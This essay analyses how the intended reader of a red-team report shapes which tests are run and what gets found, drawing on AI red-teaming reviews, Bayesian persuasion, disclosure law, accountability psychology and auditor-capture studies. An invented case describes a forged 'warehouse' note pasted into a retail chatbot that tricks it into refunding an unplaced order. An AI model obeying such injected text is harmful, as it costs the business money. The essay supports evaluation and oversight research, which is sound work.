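# How the Intended Reader of a Red-Team Report Affects What Gets Found

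## What is a red-team report, and who reads it?

Red teaming is the practice of testing a system by acting as an adversary would, to find its faults. The system can be a battle plan, a building, a computer network or an AI model. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, gives the example of a bank that hires a team to break into its vault. If the team gets in, the vault has a weakness, and if it doesn't, the bank has some evidence that its defences work, but only against the kind of burglar the team imitated. For example, a team that uses lockpicks and rope learns little about whether someone could talk an employee into opening the door.

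A red-team report usually describes what testers tried when they attacked a system, which attacks worked and how serious the faults are. Engineers who must repair the system have good reason to want a long list of faults, but a company may prefer a short one if it needs compliance evidence, meaning a test result it can use to show a regulator, customer or court that it has met a requirement. The intended reader, meaning the person or body the testers write for, could therefore affect which test the testers, or whoever hires them, choose to run, as well as how the report is written.

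### From war games to language models

The idea of red-teaming is older than the term. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, repeat a suggestion that it dates to the thirteenth century, when the Catholic Church created the Devil's Advocate to argue against candidates for sainthood. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, begin with the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a tabletop war game with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used the same colours in simulations it ran for the US government, with red for the Soviet Union.

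The method spread to computer security in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) began sending red teams against classified systems. *AI Integrity*, a 2026 proposal for government-led tests of AI companies, cites a later exercise, Eligible Receiver 97, as a model. It recounts how an NSA team using only public tools and off-the-shelf equipment simulated attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure, and the defences proved inadequate. The Defense Department had ordered the exercise and ran the military networks, so it could act on the findings.

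Majumdar and colleagues write that few people in AI knew the term "red-teaming" when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, unless they had worked in the military or in security. Less than a year later, more than 2,000 volunteers at the hacker conference DEF CON were trying to make large language models produce harmful text. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the riskiest models to share their red-team results with the federal government. A later administration rescinded the order, but by then regulators had joined commanders and network defenders as readers of red-team reports.

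### Penetration tests and audits

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system under an agreed scope, which sets out what the testers may attack, by which methods, with what access and for how long. Automated scanners only list known weaknesses. IEEE's *Penetration Testing* explains that a penetration tester checks whether an attacker could chain these weaknesses together to reach something valuable, such as an administrator's account. Red team exercises also assess how well the organisation defends itself, and the attackers may deceive staff by email, by telephone or in person, according to the US federal security control on the subject, which the website ATO Pathways reproduces.

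The official US definition of penetration testing has come to include specific limits on testers. An old government wording, in ATIS's *penetration testing* glossary entry, has testers working under "no constraints other than those that would be applied to ordinary users". The newer wording from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which appears in Open Risk Manual's *Penetration Testing*, has them "working under specific constraints". Two glossary entries cannot show that tests got easier, but under the newer definition somebody has to set the limits.

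An auditor, by contrast, checks a system or organisation against stated criteria and gives an opinion on whether it meets them. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, cite an older warning by the security researchers Wood and Duggan that red teaming "is not an audit", because people who mistake it for one may share less about possible vulnerabilities. The same techniques serve both purposes, however, and a NIST testing guide by Souppaya and Scarfone (2008) lists finding vulnerabilities and verifying compliance as two of their uses.

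### Readers, and the people behind them

Engineers read a red-team report to repair the system, so they need the exact inputs that caused each failure. CSET surveyed 23 red-teaming tools and related resources and noted that full logs suit debugging, while summary scores suit comparisons and leaderboards. Executives read the report to decide whether to approve a launch. *From Battlefield to Boardroom* (2026), which proposes a red-teaming method for company boards, cautions that a finding from its method "does not establish compliance, safety, or legality". Regulators read the report to check whether the developer has met a duty, and they may punish a developer that has not.

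Customers read a red-team report to decide whether to buy, litigants to find evidence, and journalists to find a story. Gillespie and colleagues observe that business clients ask for customer-service chatbots that do not make things up. These clients have a financial reason, since a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable in 2024 for a wrong answer from its support chatbot.

A report can also reach people it wasn't written for. As an expert witness in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, the computer scientist Damon McCoy cited the company's internal tests of its AI chatbots. In those tests, the chatbots violated content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. The public learned of the results through the press, in stories such as Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026).

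A red-team report involves four roles that are easy to confuse: who pays for the test, who chooses the tester, who reads the report, and who can punish someone because of it. When a software vendor commissions a penetration test to satisfy a customer, the vendor pays and chooses the tester, while the customer reads the report and can punish the vendor by taking its business elsewhere. When a developer's own staff test a model for its engineers, the developer fills all four roles, and it can punish the testers because it employs them. A long list of faults means some repair work for that developer and perhaps a delay. If the developer must send the same list to a regulator, it has paid for evidence that the regulator could use against it.

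Separating who pays, who tests and who reads helps in judging evidence. If a study finds that testers paid by a regulator find more than testers paid by the developer, the cause might be the money, the choice of tester or the reader. Independence in one role also doesn't bring power in another. Feffer and colleagues point out that an internal team's conflict of interest may keep it from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while an outside team may recommend this but have no power to enforce it.

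### Where a reader can affect the result

Security testers and their hosts agree on "rules of engagement" before any attack. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that these rules shape the results because they give priority to certain risks, methods and kinds of expertise. The rules also set when the team may disclose its findings. AI red teams often skip this step, or at least leave it out of their papers. None of the 99 papers that Sinha and colleagues drew on reported a pre-engagement stage.

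Red teams also differ in access and time. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, crowdworkers and conference visitors had about 30 to 50 minutes per task and could reach the model only through its ordinary interface. Some experts worked with versions that had no safety guardrails, and two developers reported six to seven months of red teaming before release. The difficulty of the attacks depends partly on tools. A benchmark runs a fixed set of prompts, so it is quick and repeatable but cannot adapt when the model refuses. Somebody must also decide when to stop testing. Some testers with little time kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so they could record many successes while leaving whole areas untested.

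After the attacks, someone rates how severe each fault is and decides which answers count as failures and which are acceptable. Many teams then reduce the results to an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced forbidden output. Two exercises can have the same rate but measure different things, so *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) calls for more care in comparing them. The last steps are to word the report and publish it. Developers published specific examples of harmful output in only three of the six exercises reviewed by Feffer and colleagues.

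In an invented case, a retailer's chatbot answers questions about orders and can issue small refunds. A large client wants a certificate that the vendor has red-teamed it. The vendor's compliance manager limits the test to the language model and leaves out the refund function, which the client's standard does not mention. The testers get a week and an ordinary chat window. They run 500 prompts from a published list (slurs, bomb recipes, requests for strangers' addresses) and then stop. The chatbot refuses 490. The testers rate the ten failures as minor, reasoning that real shoppers do not talk that way. Everything in the report is true, including its statement that the chatbot resisted 98% of adversarial prompts, with no critical findings. The vendor puts the summary on its website.

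Now suppose the vendor's engineers order the test because they are worried about refunds. The scope covers the refund function and the order database, and the testers get three weeks, the chatbot's hidden instructions and its logs. They spend a morning on the published list, then start behaving like dishonest customers. On the fourth day, one of them pastes a forged note from "the warehouse" into the chat, and the chatbot refunds an order that nobody placed. The testers vary the note until they know which phrase triggers the refund. They rate the fault as critical because it loses the company money, and they put the exact text of the note on the first page of the report, which nobody outside the company sees.

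This case is invented, so it isn't evidence about real ones. The first test also has merit, because a client comparing five vendors needs the same prompts for all five. Engineers have blind spots too. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), an account of a public red-teaming exercise, discusses the complaint that in-house teams are not blinded enough and favour the developer's categories of harm over those that users might name.

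### The "security theater" criticism

The worry that AI red teaming is security theater, which makes people feel safer without making them much safer, comes largely from a 2024 review by Feffer and colleagues. The review covers 104 research papers and six exercises, which tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the assorted models at DEF CON. All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. Descriptions of the repairs were often so vague that outsiders could not tell whether the developer had dealt with the problem, and the reviewers feared that red teaming could shrink to "an approval-stamping process". They concluded that public talk of red teaming did more to calm regulators than to offer them a concrete solution.

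That is weaker evidence of soft testing than the phrase suggests. A company that shelves a model has little reason to publish a red-team report on it, so a search of public reports would tend to miss the cases where red teaming stopped a release. In each of the six exercises, red teaming also exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, which testing done only for show does not usually do. The review gives better evidence about what happened after the testers reported than about how hard they had tried.

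Later critics have mostly made the same point. Majumdar and colleagues call red teaming "merely a performative exercise" if there is no process for tracking and fixing what it finds. They also object that AI red teams attack models and neglect the organisations and software around them. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025) says the problem is how people read the results. Readers often take "we red-teamed it" as a guarantee, even though a red team can only prove that flaws exist, never that there are none.

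Demand for compliance evidence is growing. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) predicts that automated red teaming will supply "audit-ready artifacts" as regulation arrives. But *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, from the industry body Tech Coalition, warns against rewarding the companies that report the fewest failures, because more harmful outputs may simply mean better testing.

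### Three claims and the evidence they need

The suspicion contains three claims, any of which could be true without the others. The first is that testing for compliance evidence leads to easier tests, with a narrower scope, less time or weaker attacks. The second is that it leads to safer wording, which describes the same fault in terms that expose the developer to less blame. The third is that it produces fewer surprising findings, meaning faults that nobody at the commissioning organisation had thought to list beforehand. The refund trick was one such finding, unlike the ten slurs and recipes.

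In an ideal experiment, researchers would give many comparable teams identical copies of one system, with some faults planted in advance, and pay each team the same. They would tell half the teams, chosen at random, that their report will go to the engineers, and the other half that it will go to a regulator. They would then count the faults each half finds, and judges who do not know the intended reader would grade the wording. A second round would let the system's owner negotiate the scope, since much of the intended reader's effect may come from that negotiation. No known study does this with red teams.

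The closest evidence on how a report's intended reader affects its findings comes from an experiment that varied testers' instructions. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. They gave the rewritten instructions to a single attacking model and launched 22,500 attacks on five target models. Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions typically shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the target model, which shifted them by about 1.31. The researchers conclude that coverage is "largely a design decision, not a discovery".

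Against GLM-5.2, a well-guarded model, instructions that asked for physical harm in general succeeded 13.9% of the time, compared with 5.3% for instructions that named the manufacture of the poison ricin. Developers guard hardest against notorious dangers, so a compliance list of those dangers may send testers to where the defences are best. For psychological harm, however, the most specific instructions did best. Instructions that defined harm explicitly succeeded less often than those that didn't (15.1% against 18.7%), but the definitions came with particular source texts, and something else in those texts could explain the difference.

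Feffer and colleagues did not vary the report's reader in their experiment. They also catalogued thirteen ways in which instructions differed across 228 earlier exercises and methods, and the audience for the results is not among them. Their experiment shows that a sentence in a brief can change what a red team finds, but not whether a client who fears a regulator would write a different sentence. The attacker in the simulation was also a language model, with no fee or repeat work at stake.

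## Why would the reader of a report change the test itself?

A client who fears a regulator may order a different test from one who wants a list of repairs. Economists have modelled two reasons. A company can win approval with an easy test when a hard one would lose it, and a company that must disclose whatever it finds may prefer not to look. Psychologists have studied a third reason. People think differently when they know what their reader wants to hear, which could affect even testers with nothing to gain.

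### Choosing a test to win approval

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) examines whether someone can sway a rational person just by choosing which evidence to gather. Its main example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, and must then report the outcome in full. A perfect investigation would lead the judge to convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

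The same arithmetic applies to a red-team test. Suppose that 40% of AI systems are safe, that developers and the regulator both know this, and that the regulator approves any system that is at least 50% likely to be safe. The regulator would approve nothing without a test and 40% of systems with a perfect one. A developer can get more systems approved with a test that passes every safe system and two thirds of the unsafe ones. Out of 100 systems, 40 safe and 40 unsafe ones pass. A system that passes is exactly 50% likely to be safe, so the regulator approves all 80.

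Nobody has to lie for this to work, and the developer doesn't have to know which systems are unsafe, only roughly where faults tend to be. Suppose a third of unsafe chatbots have their fault in the language model and the rest have it in the tools attached to the model. A test of the language model alone will pass every safe system, along with the two thirds of unsafe ones whose faults are in the tools. Every fault in the report is real. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that, under the sender's best test, a reader who takes the action the sender likes least can be certain that it is the right one. A regulator can therefore trust a fail from such a test much more than a pass.

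The regulator gains nothing from the arrangement. If it rejected all 100 systems without a test, it would be right about 60 of them. With the developer's test, it correctly approves 40 and correctly rejects 20, so it is still right about 60.

A stricter regulator leads the developer to choose a harder test. If the regulator wants to be 80% confident that a system is safe, the developer can let through only 10 of the 60 unsafe systems, and the total that pass falls to 50. In general, if a share *p* of systems is safe and the regulator needs a higher confidence *c*, the developer can get at most *p*/*c* of all systems approved. That gives 0.4/0.5, or 80%, when the regulator needs 50% confidence, and 0.4/0.8, or 50%, when it needs 80%.

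The developer benefits from the easy test because the regulator makes a yes-or-no decision. Half the systems that pass are unsafe, but a barely sufficient pass earns the same approval as a convincing one. Suppose instead that an insurer cut the developer's premium by a fixed amount for every extra point of confidence. Unsafe systems that passed would lower the insurer's confidence in each pass, and so the discount, and the developer would gain nothing on average by softening the test. A developer also doesn't need to persuade a reader who would approve anyway, so its best choice is a test that reveals nothing, or no test at all.

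### What if the reader cannot see the scope?

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the reader knows how the sender designed the test and the sender reports the result truthfully. They argue that these assumptions are nearly true in some fields. Medical researchers, for example, must register a clinical trial before they enrol anyone if they want a major journal to consider it. Tobacco companies that commission outside studies of smoking can limit how precise the studies are, but may find it difficult to suppress the results afterwards.

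AI red teaming has no equivalent of the trial registry, and many published papers don't explain how the testers and their hosts agreed on the rules. If a regulator cannot see the scope and trusts any pass, the developer can order a test that no system fails and win approval for all 100. A suspicious regulator would ignore the pass and approve none. So a developer has good reason to hide the scope from a trusting reader and publish it for a suspicious one. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that a sender who cannot commit to honest reporting never gains more from a rational reader than one who can, so the approval rate in this example cannot exceed 80% unless the regulator is naive.

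The developer must also know what its reader will accept. Robertson gives the judge in the courtroom example loss aversion, a tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. If the prosecutor underestimates it, persuasion fails completely. In the AI example, a test designed for a 50% standard would get no approvals from a regulator that wants 60%. A developer that thinks the two standards equally likely can therefore expect only 40 approvals out of 100 from the easier test. A test designed for the 60% standard gets about 67 under either standard. Uncertainty about the reader can thus lead a self-interested developer to choose a harder test.

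The two sides may also disagree about how many systems are safe to begin with. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) drops the assumption that both sides start with the same beliefs, and one of its examples is a drug company deciding which animal tests to run first. The basic theory also assumes that the tester is neutral, but in practice a client often chooses the tester too. A field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, changed that arrangement.

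### What an easier test costs the engineers

Suppose each unsafe system has one fault, which costs 10 if nobody finds it before release and 2 to repair if somebody does. Without testing, the 60 unsafe systems in every 100 cost 600, or an average of 6 per system across all 100. A perfect test finds all 60 faults and saves 8 on each, or 4.8 per system. The developer's test for the 50% standard finds only 20 faults and saves 1.6 per system.

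| Confidence the reader demands | Systems that pass, out of 100 | Unsafe systems among them | Saving to engineers, per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80 | 40 | 1.6 |
| 60% | 67 | 27 | 2.7 |
| 80% | 50 | 10 | 4.0 |
| 95% | 42 | 2 | 4.6 |
| Certainty (perfect test) | 40 | 0 | 4.8 |

Engineers have no threshold, since every fault they find is worth another 8. As the reader becomes stricter, the test that wins the most approvals also becomes more useful for repairs, so testing for compliance and testing for repair differ most when the reader is easy to satisfy.

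These calculations leave out the cost of the test. If a perfect test costs over 3.2 more per system than the easy one, engineers who pay for it themselves will choose the easy one too. An easy test is therefore weak evidence that whoever chose it wanted to please a regulator, because a small budget would also explain the choice.

They also leave out what happens after a failure. A developer that can repair a system and resubmit it has less to fear from a hard test, but whether it wants one depends on who bears the loss from the faults that remain. Repair costs 2 and the eventual loss is 10, so a developer would want to know about a fault if it expected to bear more than 2 of that loss, but not if nearly all of it fell on users.

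### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

A company can only disclose what it knows. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model firms that do not know how dangerous their products are but can pay to find out. Customers know the average risk of such products, but not whether a particular firm has tested its own. A firm that tests must publish the result under mandatory disclosure, but under voluntary disclosure it can publish good results and withhold bad ones.

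An example with invented numbers shows the effect. A firm's product is equally likely to be low-risk or high-risk. The firm earns 10 if customers know the risk is low, 2 if they know it is high, and 5 if they know nobody has tested it. Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that tests earns 6 on average, so testing is worth 1. Under voluntary disclosure, a firm with bad news can stay silent. Customers are a little suspicious of silent firms, so a silent firm earns 4, which is less than 5 but still more than 2. A firm that tests now earns 7 on average (half the time 10, half the time 4), while one that doesn't test earns 4, so testing is worth 3. If the test costs 2, firms will run it only where disclosure is voluntary.

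In Polinsky and Shavell's model, silence protects a firm because customers can't tell whether it is hiding bad results or never tested. If customers knew that every firm had tested, they would assume the worst of any that said nothing. The silent firms with the least bad results would then disclose them to set themselves apart, followed by the next least bad, until nearly all had disclosed. Silence would therefore protect a firm less in an industry where everyone expects a red-team test before release.

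Liability for hiding a known danger has a similar effect, since a company can't hide a danger it never learned about. Some companies put their test reports under their lawyers' control, which may let the companies learn about a fault without having to hand over the report.

Polinsky and Shavell do not conclude that disclosure duties are a mistake. Mandatory disclosure gives customers more of what firms already know, while voluntary disclosure leads firms to learn more, and either can be better for society overall. They also give conditions under which the duty stops discouraging tests:

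- Under strict liability, a firm pays for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Customers then have no reason to care about the risk, because they will get compensation, so disclosure rules make no difference to the firm. Under a negligence rule, which makes a firm pay only if it was careless, the discouragement remains. Firms take enough care to avoid paying, so customers still bear the losses.
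- If the government could dictate exactly which tests firms run, a duty to publish the results could not reduce testing.
- If the state had no chance of finding out what a firm knows, the firm could test, hide a bad result and behave as if disclosure were voluntary. The model assumes that the state has some chance, since otherwise it could not enforce the duty.

The second condition is hard to meet because regulators do not know enough to specify every useful test. As Polinsky and Shavell note, US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one, and not to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must expose their products to a flame for 30 minutes, but need not check whether the smoke is toxic. A required test can ensure that somebody looks for the listed hazards while leaving the firm free not to learn about others.

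The theory fits red teaming imperfectly because a firm in the basic model can respond to bad news by changing its price or keeping quiet, but not by repairing the product, and repair is the main reason engineers test. If the firm in the invented example could turn a high-risk product into a low-risk one for 3, a firm that tested would earn 10 half the time and 7 the other half, or 8.5 on average. No firm that tested would have bad news left to hide, so customers would treat a silent firm as untested and it would earn 5. Testing would be worth 3.5 with or without the duty. A duty to report even repaired faults could discourage testing again, if readers punished the firm for having had them.

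In the model, firms also either test or don't. A red-team exercise is closer to a bundle of small tests, and the developer can leave any of them out. It seems reasonable to expect a developer to drop the attacks most likely to produce bad news, but that extends the theory. Polinsky and Shavell's argument is also mathematical, and they offer no data on how often firms avoid testing.

### When testers know what the reader wants

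A tester might test less rigorously without intending to deceive anyone. In psychology, accountability means expecting to have to justify one's judgments to someone else. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when this expectation reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. Generally, people who know their audience's views shift towards them, while people who don't know them think more critically about their own views.

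An earlier experiment by Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, shows both effects. They asked 325 people for their views on four political questions, including the death penalty and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some answered anonymously, while others expected to defend their answers to a liberal, a conservative or someone whose politics they did not know. Half wrote down their thoughts before taking a position, and half afterwards.

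Among those who wrote their thoughts first, people who expected a liberal listener gave more liberal answers than the anonymous group (5.49 against 4.80 on a seven-point scale), and people who expected a conservative gave more conservative ones (4.37). Those who did not know their listener's politics hardly changed their answers but reasoned in a more complex way. On a scale where 1 means seeing one side of an issue and 3 means seeing at least two, they scored 2.05, clearly above the anonymous group's 1.56 but far below the maximum of 7.

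The results were different for people who had already committed themselves to a position. When they expected to defend their answers, they reasoned more simply than the anonymous group and mostly collected arguments for what they had said. This suggests that a red-team tester who has told a client early on that a system looks sound may become worse at finding its faults.

In the same experiment, people who had to take a position before writing down their thoughts did not shift towards their listener. The researchers had expected people to conform without effort, but conformity seems to have come from thinking about the listener's point of view. If the same is true of red teams, the reader may have most influence while the team is planning the test, when it has time to imagine what the reader will accept.

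Tetlock told the journalist Julie Beck (2017) that most forms of accountability do not help. Accountability works best when people respect their audience, do not know its views and feel no pressure to justify what they said earlier. *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination* adds, from earlier studies, that people must know they are accountable before they begin, and that their bias must come from overlooking evidence or from paying too little attention to how they decide.

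Carelessness and self-interest in a red team may need different remedies. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* (2025) found that accountability did not make self-interested moral judgments fairer, whether people had to answer for their reasoning or for the result. A demanding reader might make a hurried tester more thorough but have little effect on one who wants the client's next contract.

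Most of this evidence comes from settings unlike a security test. Aleksovska et al. (2019) collected 266 accountability experiments from 211 studies, including several on auditors. About 83% of the research took place in laboratories and 73% used students, who respond more strongly than professionals, according to *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* (2022). In that study, 85 Dutch judges and other legal professionals read 18 pieces of evidence about a bankrupt organisation and estimated how likely it was that its chief executive had mismanaged it. Those who expected to explain their judgment face to face remembered more of the evidence and made fewer mistakes. Two earlier rounds, with students and regulators, found no effect, apparently because many participants missed the notice that someone would assess their judgments. A regulator whom testers never meet might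 have just as little influence on them.

Professionals conform too. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) ran a simulated meeting with advertising-agency staff and found that accountability can lead managers to stress information acceptable to the people they answer to, even when other information is more accurate.

Conformity can also make a test harsher. Engineers who order a red-team exercise usually want a long list of faults, so a tester who wants to please them will look for one. A tester writing for a regulator known to be strict might also be stricter. The theory predicts a lenient compliance test only if the tester feels answerable mainly to the client who wants a pass, regardless of whom the report is formally addressed to.

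What testers must answer for also matters. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) compares two ways of judging US intelligence analysts. Process accountability rewards sound methods, and outcome accountability rewards correct results. Checks on method can turn into paperwork that mainly protects the organisation from awkward questions, and people can manipulate a score. At the food company H. J. Heinz, for instance, managers whose bonuses depended on rising profits shifted shipment dates to produce them. Tetlock and Mellers suggest that intelligence managers could raise their accuracy scores by taking on more easy predictions. Similarly, the testers of the retailer's chatbot could raise their score from 98% to 99% by adding 500 more prompts that the chatbot was sure to refuse, even though the same ten failures would remain.

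## Do examiners find less when the party they examine hires them?

Audit capture happens when an examiner comes to serve the interests of the party it examines. It is hard to study in red teams because outsiders can rarely tell which faults a team missed. Economists and psychologists have studied it among people who measure factory pollution, inspect working conditions, rate bonds, audit accounts and assess offenders. In some of these fields, a second measurement or a later event can show whether the first examiner was right.

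### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly audits of industrial plants that could pollute heavily. The plant hires and pays a private audit firm, whose staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons to measure pollutants in the plant's waste water and boiler fumes. The firm reports to both the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules look strict on paper. Auditors must renew their certificates every two years, can lose them for inaccurate reports, and cannot audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

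In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report that regulators, auditors and plants all considered these audits unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, cost about 40,000. Some auditors had therefore probably not taken all the readings they reported. The regulator reviewed the reports mostly as a formality, but it could close a plant that didn't submit one.

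The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that needed this type of audit. They assigned 233 of them at random to a system with four changes:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work at an average plant and leave a small profit.
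- Staff from engineering colleges backchecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. A backcheck is an unannounced repeat measurement by a second examiner, used to check the first. Auditors knew the odds, but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
- In the second year, auditors earned more for accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the backchecks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

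The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took unannounced readings at a sample of these plants, without telling the auditors that anyone might check their work.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, but the backchecks showed that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of plants as just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with only 19% in the backchecks. Across all pollutants, auditors reported about 85% of readings as within the limits, compared with 56% in the backchecks, so about 29% of readings falsely showed compliance.

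Plants cleaning up just enough to comply would not explain why the auditors' readings bunched below the limit, because the backchecks would then have bunched there too. The auditors also overlooked some very clean plants. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just below the limit was cheaper than measuring and documenting a very low one. Making up readings goes further than the persuasion model allows, since its tester picks an easy test but reports the result truthfully.

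The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them. For suspended particles, auditors still put 39% of plants in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks. Better auditors don't explain the improvement, because 15 of the 34 audit firms active in the second year worked under both systems at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems, reported compliance was 18 percentage points lower at the plants that had not chosen their auditor.

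Plants reacted to the more honest reports by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than in the comparison group. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants probably improved most because the regulator usually saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far over the limit. The size of the reduction also depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11, although they give reasons to think the extreme readings were real.

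Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking for its auditors in January 2015, according to 3ie, an organisation that supported the research.

The experiment has two limits that matter for red teaming. The first is that the four changes were tested as a package, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. Some of the improvement may also have come from a realistic budget, because the fee was nearly double what other plants paid and, unlike the old price, covered the laboratory work. Duflo and colleagues doubt that a higher fee would have done much alone, because an auditor whom nobody checked could have kept the money.

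The second limit is that the regulator received the reports under both systems, so the experiment shows what happens when examiners stop depending on the party they examine, but not what happens when the reader changes. It does show that a powerful official reader is not enough to ensure accurate reports, because auditors in the usual system still wrote what the plant wanted even though the regulator could close it. If red teams behave similarly, whether the developer can replace the tester may matter more than whether the report goes to a regulator or to engineers.

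The auditors also measured a fixed list of pollutants, so the experiment has no bearing on whether dependent examiners find fewer surprises.

### Does payment alone matter?

In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, some trapped by locked exits and barred windows. Weeks earlier, auditors had certified that the factory met SA8000, an international standard for working conditions. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, cite the fire as a reason to ask what affects the number of violations such auditors report.

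The study covered 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all conducted by one auditing company on behalf of brands that bought from the factories. The auditors looked for violations such as child labour, unpaid minimum wages and blocked fire exits. The brand paid for some audits, and the factory or its agent paid for others. When the factory or its agent paid, auditors reported 8% fewer violations, or about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5.

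That gap is far smaller than the one in Gujarat. The settings differ too much for a direct comparison, but control over the audit plausibly explains the difference. A Gujarat plant chose its auditor and could drop one that reported too much. In the supply-chain data, the brand nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid usually had little control over the audit.

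Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory over time, which rules out the explanation that factories that pay for their own audits are better run. Their interviews also suggested that brands did not decide who would pay based on a factory's record. However, the study adjusted for the brand's home country, not the individual brand. A brand that makes its suppliers pay may also care less about the results, and auditors may notice this. No one rechecked the audits, so the true number of violations is unknown.

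Payment was only one of several influences on how many violations auditors reported, and the study was not designed mainly to test it. Each extra course taken by a team's best-trained member went with 0.14 more reported violations, so who paid mattered about as much as four courses. Auditors reported 4% fewer violations if a member of the team had audited the factory before, perhaps because that member had grown friendly with the managers or looked for the same problems as last time. A developer that always hires the same red team might therefore get fewer findings even if nobody on the team is trying to please it.

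The data also include 751 audits that followed the protocol of an outside scheme. Factories sometimes sought these audits to earn a certificate, so they are roughly equivalent to testing done to produce evidence of compliance. Short and colleagues found no clear difference in the number of violations between these audits and the others. This is only weak evidence against the suspicion that certificates lead to lenient audits, because a protocol can also change what auditors look for.

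### Credit ratings before and after borrowers began to pay

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Rating agencies once charged the investors who used the grades, but in the early 1970s they began to charge the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's switched first, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed four years later, in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses this gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds.

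While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P began charging issuers too, in 1974, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer roughly $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. Because Moody's had rated the same bonds, a general improvement in the bonds cannot explain the rise. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with a greater conflict of interest, which Jiang and colleagues measured by higher expected fees or lower credit quality. Another change at S&P in 1974 could explain the rise only if it affected those bonds and not the others.

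Higher ratings can reflect better information, because a company that pays a rating agency may also tell it things that the public doesn't know. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), a reanalysis of the same period published in *The Journal of Accounting and Economics*, found that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults once issuers paid them. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher future profits. The reanalysis concludes that the rise in ratings found by Jiang and colleagues is consistent with ratings that carried more information.

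Both findings could be right, since an agency can become better at telling strong bonds from weak ones while grading all of them a little too generously. In red teaming, likewise, a short list of faults does not prove bias. A developer may share the model's hidden instructions and internal logs with a contractor it trusts but refuse them to an outsider. The contractor might then miss fewer faults and also have good reason to judge some apparent faults harmless. To tell a well-informed examiner from a lenient one, researchers need an independent measure of the truth, such as the backchecks in Gujarat or a record of later defaults.

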